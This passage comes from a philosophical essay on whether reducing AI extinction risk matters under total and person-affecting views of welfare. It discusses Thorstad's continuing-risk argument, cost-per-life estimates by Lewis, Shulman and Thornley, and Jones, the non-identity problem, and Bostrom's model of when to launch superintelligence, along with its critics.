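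Strictly speaking, the theory that ends up guiding the decision is a critical-level view. Someone who divides their credence equally between the total view and a critical level of 10 should act as if the level were 5. If they give a lot of credence to very high critical levels, or expect future lives to be mediocre, the same method implies that they should avoid a large future population.

The method also needs a common scale. Total and person-affecting views share a natural one, because both can give the same value to an extra unit of welfare for a living person. A sum and an average have no such obvious match, and multiplying all the average view's values by a million would leave its rankings unchanged while making it a million times more influential. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that if we choose the scale to give each theory equal influence, it is much harder for the total view to outweigh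 the others.

The main objection to this method is that it can require a person to follow a theory they doubt merely because the stakes are enormous on that theory. Someone who is 99.9% sure that the total view is false, because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, would have to act as if it were true. They might have to choose Z over A, or at least a vast population with lives barely above their effective critical level. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who reject the method for this reason, but reply that the implication is less repugnant than the original Repugnant Conclusion, because most of the rival theories rank A above Z by only a modest amount while the total view can rank Z far above A.

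Refusing to weigh the stakes also has odd results. A person who follows their favourite theory might have only 10% credence in it, and so choose an option they are 90% sure is much worse. The objection to weighing them is most convincing when the credence is tiny, as with other gambles on tiny probabilities. But someone with 30% credence in the total view would be ignoring a substantial chance of being badly wrong if they ignored what it implies about extinction.

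### Continuing risk

All these calculations assume that humanity would survive long enough for 10^15 more people to live. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this is hard to reconcile with the high existential risk that many longtermists believe in. His challenge works even if the total view is true.

Suppose each century of human life has value v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future, counted from the end of a century that humanity has just survived and including that century's value, is v ÷ r. If we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of surviving it rises by f × r. The gain is therefore

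f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

However high the risk is, even eliminating it for this century is worth only one extra century, because the same risk returns in the next.

The effect on the worked example is large. If ten billion people live in each century at welfare 80, v is 8 × 10^11, and a one-in-a-million cut in this century's risk is worth 10^-6 × v ÷ r.

| Risk per century | Value of the risk cut | Compared with the rival act (5 × 10^7) |
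|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 × 10^6 | Rival wins by 12.5 to 1 |
| 1% | 8 × 10^7 | Risk cut wins by 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 8 × 10^8 | Risk cut wins by 16 to 1 |
| 0.001% | 8 × 10^10 | Risk cut wins by 1,600 to 1 |

The original figure of 10^15 lives corresponds to the last row, in which humanity has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying out each century.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. In one model, preventing biological catastrophes cost between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. When he added a 20% risk per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health programmes.

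Cutting risk is worth more if each century is better than the last, but even rapid growth does not make its value astronomical if the risk stays at 20% per century. If the nth century, counting from this one, is worth n² times as much as the present century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 4.5 times the value of the present century.

Longtermists' best reply is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the danger is concentrated in the next few centuries and that a civilisation that survives them will face very little risk afterwards. If a risk of 20% per century lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, it is worth only a tenth of a century, since humanity would probably not survive the period anyway. Thorstad doubts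 that growing wisdom or wealth will make us safe quickly enough. He sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. That argument matters a great deal to people who put AI first, because reducing the risk could have astronomical value if one dangerous transition is followed by lasting safety.

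## Is AI risk still a priority if creating future people has no value?

Everyone alive today would lose something if humanity died out, so even a person-affecting view gives us a reason to prevent extinction. This reason was weak in the worked example above because the act cut the risk by only one in a million, but it is much stronger when the cut is larger. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considered whether mathematicians should help with AI safety. He wrote that if they could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

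The calculation multiplies 0.001 by the world's current population of about 8.2 billion, so it counts only people who already exist. Gowers also wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing us all within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. That thought makes sense without a theory about the value of creating people.

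### How large the risk has to be

If only living people count, tiny reductions in risk no longer matter much. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 82 lives, compared with a million on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population. So this case for AI safety needs a sizeable risk and a realistic way of reducing it.

If only living people count, whether AI safety is a better use of money than bednets depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves 82,000 living people in expectation, at about $12,000 each. Their figure for bednets works out at $4,000 per life, so bednets save about three times as many lives per dollar, and their advantage is larger in years of life because they mostly save young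 children. But Greaves and MacAskill assumed only a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe. If the chance is 1% and the same money prevents the same share of it, the cost falls to $1,200 per life, and AI safety saves about three times as many lives per dollar as bednets.

*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates that AI safety work saves a life for $375, compared with $4,500 for bednets. But it also estimates that animal welfare work achieves the equivalent of saving a human life for $450, and concludes that strongly prioritising existential risk may depend on counting future people.

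Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, was less optimistic. The estimate covers extinction from any cause and makes these assumptions:

- There are 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left, so extinction would cost 247 billion years of life.
- The risk is 1% per century, or 0.01% per year.
- Spending $1 billion in a year cuts that year's risk by one hundredth.

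Multiplying these figures gives 247,000 years of life for $1 billion, or about $4,000 per year. When Lewis used ranges instead of single numbers, the average cost was higher, at $9,200. That is better value than extra healthcare spending in rich countries but far worse than the best global health programmes, which cost about $100 per year of life on Thorstad's benchmark. Even if the risk were ten times higher, reducing it would cost more per year of life than those programmes do.

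Lewis disagrees with Greaves and MacAskill mainly about how much risk money can remove. Lewis assumes that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk in a single year, while Greaves and MacAskill assume it removes 1% of the AI risk over a whole century. Nobody has good evidence about how much it would remove. The difference hardly matters to someone who counts 10^24 expected future lives, but it can determine whether AI risk is still a priority for someone who counts only people alive now.

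### What governments should pay

Governments routinely spend far more than $4,000 to save a life, so spending on AI risk can be less cost-effective and still meet their standard. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply US agencies' standard cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these estimates imply that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

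"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" (Shulman and Thornley) proposes measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assumes they would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points.

- Lives saved: 0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 Americans
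- Value at $7 million per life: $1.27 trillion
- Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years: $646 billion

About $517 billion of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if benefits to everyone else are ignored. Shulman and Thornley think the package would more realistically reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, in which case its benefits would far exceed its cost.

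AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest is for pandemics. The analysis does not separate how much of the 0.1 points comes from AI. But on the same figures, a 1 in 52,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe would justify the AI spending, counting only the benefits to living Americans.

Passing this test doesn't make AI the world's top priority. The whole package would save five million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, 20 times the cost of saving a life with bednets. Shulman and Thornley see such modest conclusions as an advantage. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would in principle justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that.

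*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, considers AI alone and gives future generations no weight. His central case has a 1% chance of extinction over about a decade. Spending could remove up to half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. When he varied the assumptions at random, the best level averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was zero.

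In those runs, the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. If the risk in the central case is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best level of spending drops to zero. On the total view, by contrast, the risk cut in the worked example could be a tenth as large and still be worth 160 times as much as the rival act.

### Duties to the past and the virtues of a civilisation

Some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on anyone's welfare. Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* that our ancestors began projects that no single generation could complete, such as ending war and understanding the universe. They also handed down languages, art and knowledge, all of which would disappear with us. We might owe it to them to continue those projects and pass on what they left us.

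Ord also appeals to virtue. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast about his book *The Precipice*, he called humanity impatient and imprudent. He compared us to an adolescent, since a typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old. He likened thinking no more than two elections ahead to an adolescent thinking only about the next eight hours.

The duty to the past fits well with a person-affecting view of welfare, because we can wrong the dead by abandoning what they left us even if no unborn person loses anything. The argument from prudence is weaker. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent, who is imprudent because an older self will suffer the consequences, but if humanity dies out there will be no older self. The comparison works only if humanity has interests of its own, beyond those of the people in it.

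Both arguments can give us reason to think extinction would be worse than the deaths of eight billion people, but neither can replace the huge numbers in the astronomical-value argument. We can't use them to decide how much to spend on a given reduction in risk, or whether to worry more about AI than about nuclear war.

### People who will exist anyway

An AI takeover might leave humanity alive but oppressed. This seems to give people who hold a person-affecting view a reason to care about the distant future, because such a takeover would make life worse for people who would exist anyway.

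The difficulty is that hardly anyone who lives in the distant future would have existed whatever we did now. AI policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so they affect which people are born, as the choice facing Parfit's second mother does, but on a much larger scale. In a footnote to his 2003 paper, Bostrom observed that any act with a significant effect on the future is likely to lead to different people being born, so there will typically be no future person whose welfare it raises or lowers. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

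Suppose a careless decision today leads to an AI-backed dictatorship, and ten billion people live under it in 2200 at a welfare level of 20. If we had been more careful, ten billion different people would have lived at a level of 80. The dictatorship is not worse for anyone living under it, since their lives are worth living and they would otherwise never have been born. On a strict person-affecting view, the careless decision did no harm except to people alive today.

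Most people would find that as absurd as telling the second mother not to bother waiting.

Defenders of person-affecting views can respond by comparing whoever would live in 2200 under one policy with whoever would live then under the other. On this wider version of the view, the dictatorship causes a loss of 60 for each of ten billion people, or 6 × 10^11 in total. The loss grows with each generation that lives under the dictatorship and becomes astronomical if 10^15 people eventually do, even though making the population larger has no value on this view. Defenders of the wider version must give up the claim that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular person.

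Many people who see no value in creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones. This gives them a strong reason to prevent an AI future full of suffering, whoever the victims would be, but that reason doesn't apply to the dictatorship in the example, where lives are worth living.

### When living people gain from speed

In 2003 Bostrom asked what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. If none of the six billion people then alive would live to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He put this loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and called existential risk "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

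But he thought it unwise to put the chance of radical life extension in our lifetimes below about 1%. If some living people might survive for billions of years, they have an astronomical amount to lose, both from extinction and from dying of old age before the technology arrives. He therefore thought a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance safety against speed.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that balance for AI far more capable than people. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

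(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is less than 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold falls to 33%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. If safety research is making the technology less dangerous, it may be better to wait, but about 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

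(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r + d)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and d is the rate at which people discount future years of life. The table shows the formula's results for a risk that starts at 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay, no discounting | Risk at launch | Best delay, 3% discounting | Risk at launch |
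|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 15 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 11 years | 15% |
| 20% | 7 years | 10% | 8 years | 9% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years | 3% |

Discounting lengthens the delay because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. Very fast safety progress shortens the delay because the work is soon done. Without discounting, very slow progress makes waiting pointless. If the risk starts at 10%, it is best to launch immediately unless safety work is cutting the risk by about 20% a year.

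The best delay before launch is shorter if life afterwards would also be much better, and longer if people value their next decade more than a decade a thousand years from now. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

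### What living people want

Bostrom says that he is examining one perspective, that he has left the interests of possible future generations for later work, and that his results do not by themselves support any policy. Replying to a reader, he added that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model ignores how the benefits are distributed and how people feel about gambling with their lives.

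The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to one perspective "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, when policymakers might act on it. He also objects that Bostrom counts how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what they want. Häggström expects that most people would think it mad to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance of living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom does not discuss.

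Commenters on the paper made the related point that living people want their children to have good lives, and many want humanity to survive. Because these people already exist, a person-affecting view on which satisfying desires matters has to count what they want. Bostrom answered that people's concern for their ageing parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, roughly balances their concern for their children. That is a fair reply about families, but it doesn't address the desire for humanity to survive, which isn't balanced by a similar desire that favours an earlier launch.

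Even a moderate desire of this kind makes a large difference. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 5% a year, and no discounting, they could wait 22 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%. People disagree about how strong the desire is, and some commenters cited falling birth rates and weak climate policy as evidence that most people care little about the distant future.

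Another commenter noted that the simple model gives the same score to a 97% chance of killing everyone and to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from allowing a risky technology, and that the second plan leaves people with radically unequal lives. Both replies rely on considerations other than life expectancy, which suggests that life expectancy is a poor way to judge the first plan too.

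The model also includes no outcome worse than death. If half of all failures instead left people alive for 1,400 years, each as bad as a year in a successful future would be good, the 97% threshold would fall to 65%.

Someone who counts only living people still faces a conflict between safety and speed. If a successful launch would give everyone 1,400 years, then preventing a catastrophe saves 35 times as many years of life as it would with ordinary lifespans. Gowers's cut of 0.1 percentage points would save about 11 billion years of life instead of 330 million, which makes the case for safety research much stronger than it was on Lewis's figures. But delay also does more harm, because people who die during it lose those long lives. If the risk starts at 10%, a cut of 0.1 points justifies a delay of about 17 days, whereas Bostrom's 2003 argument for total utilitarians would justify about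 a million years. A person who cares only about the living could therefore give generously to safety research and still oppose a six-month pause unless it cut the risk by more than a percentage point.
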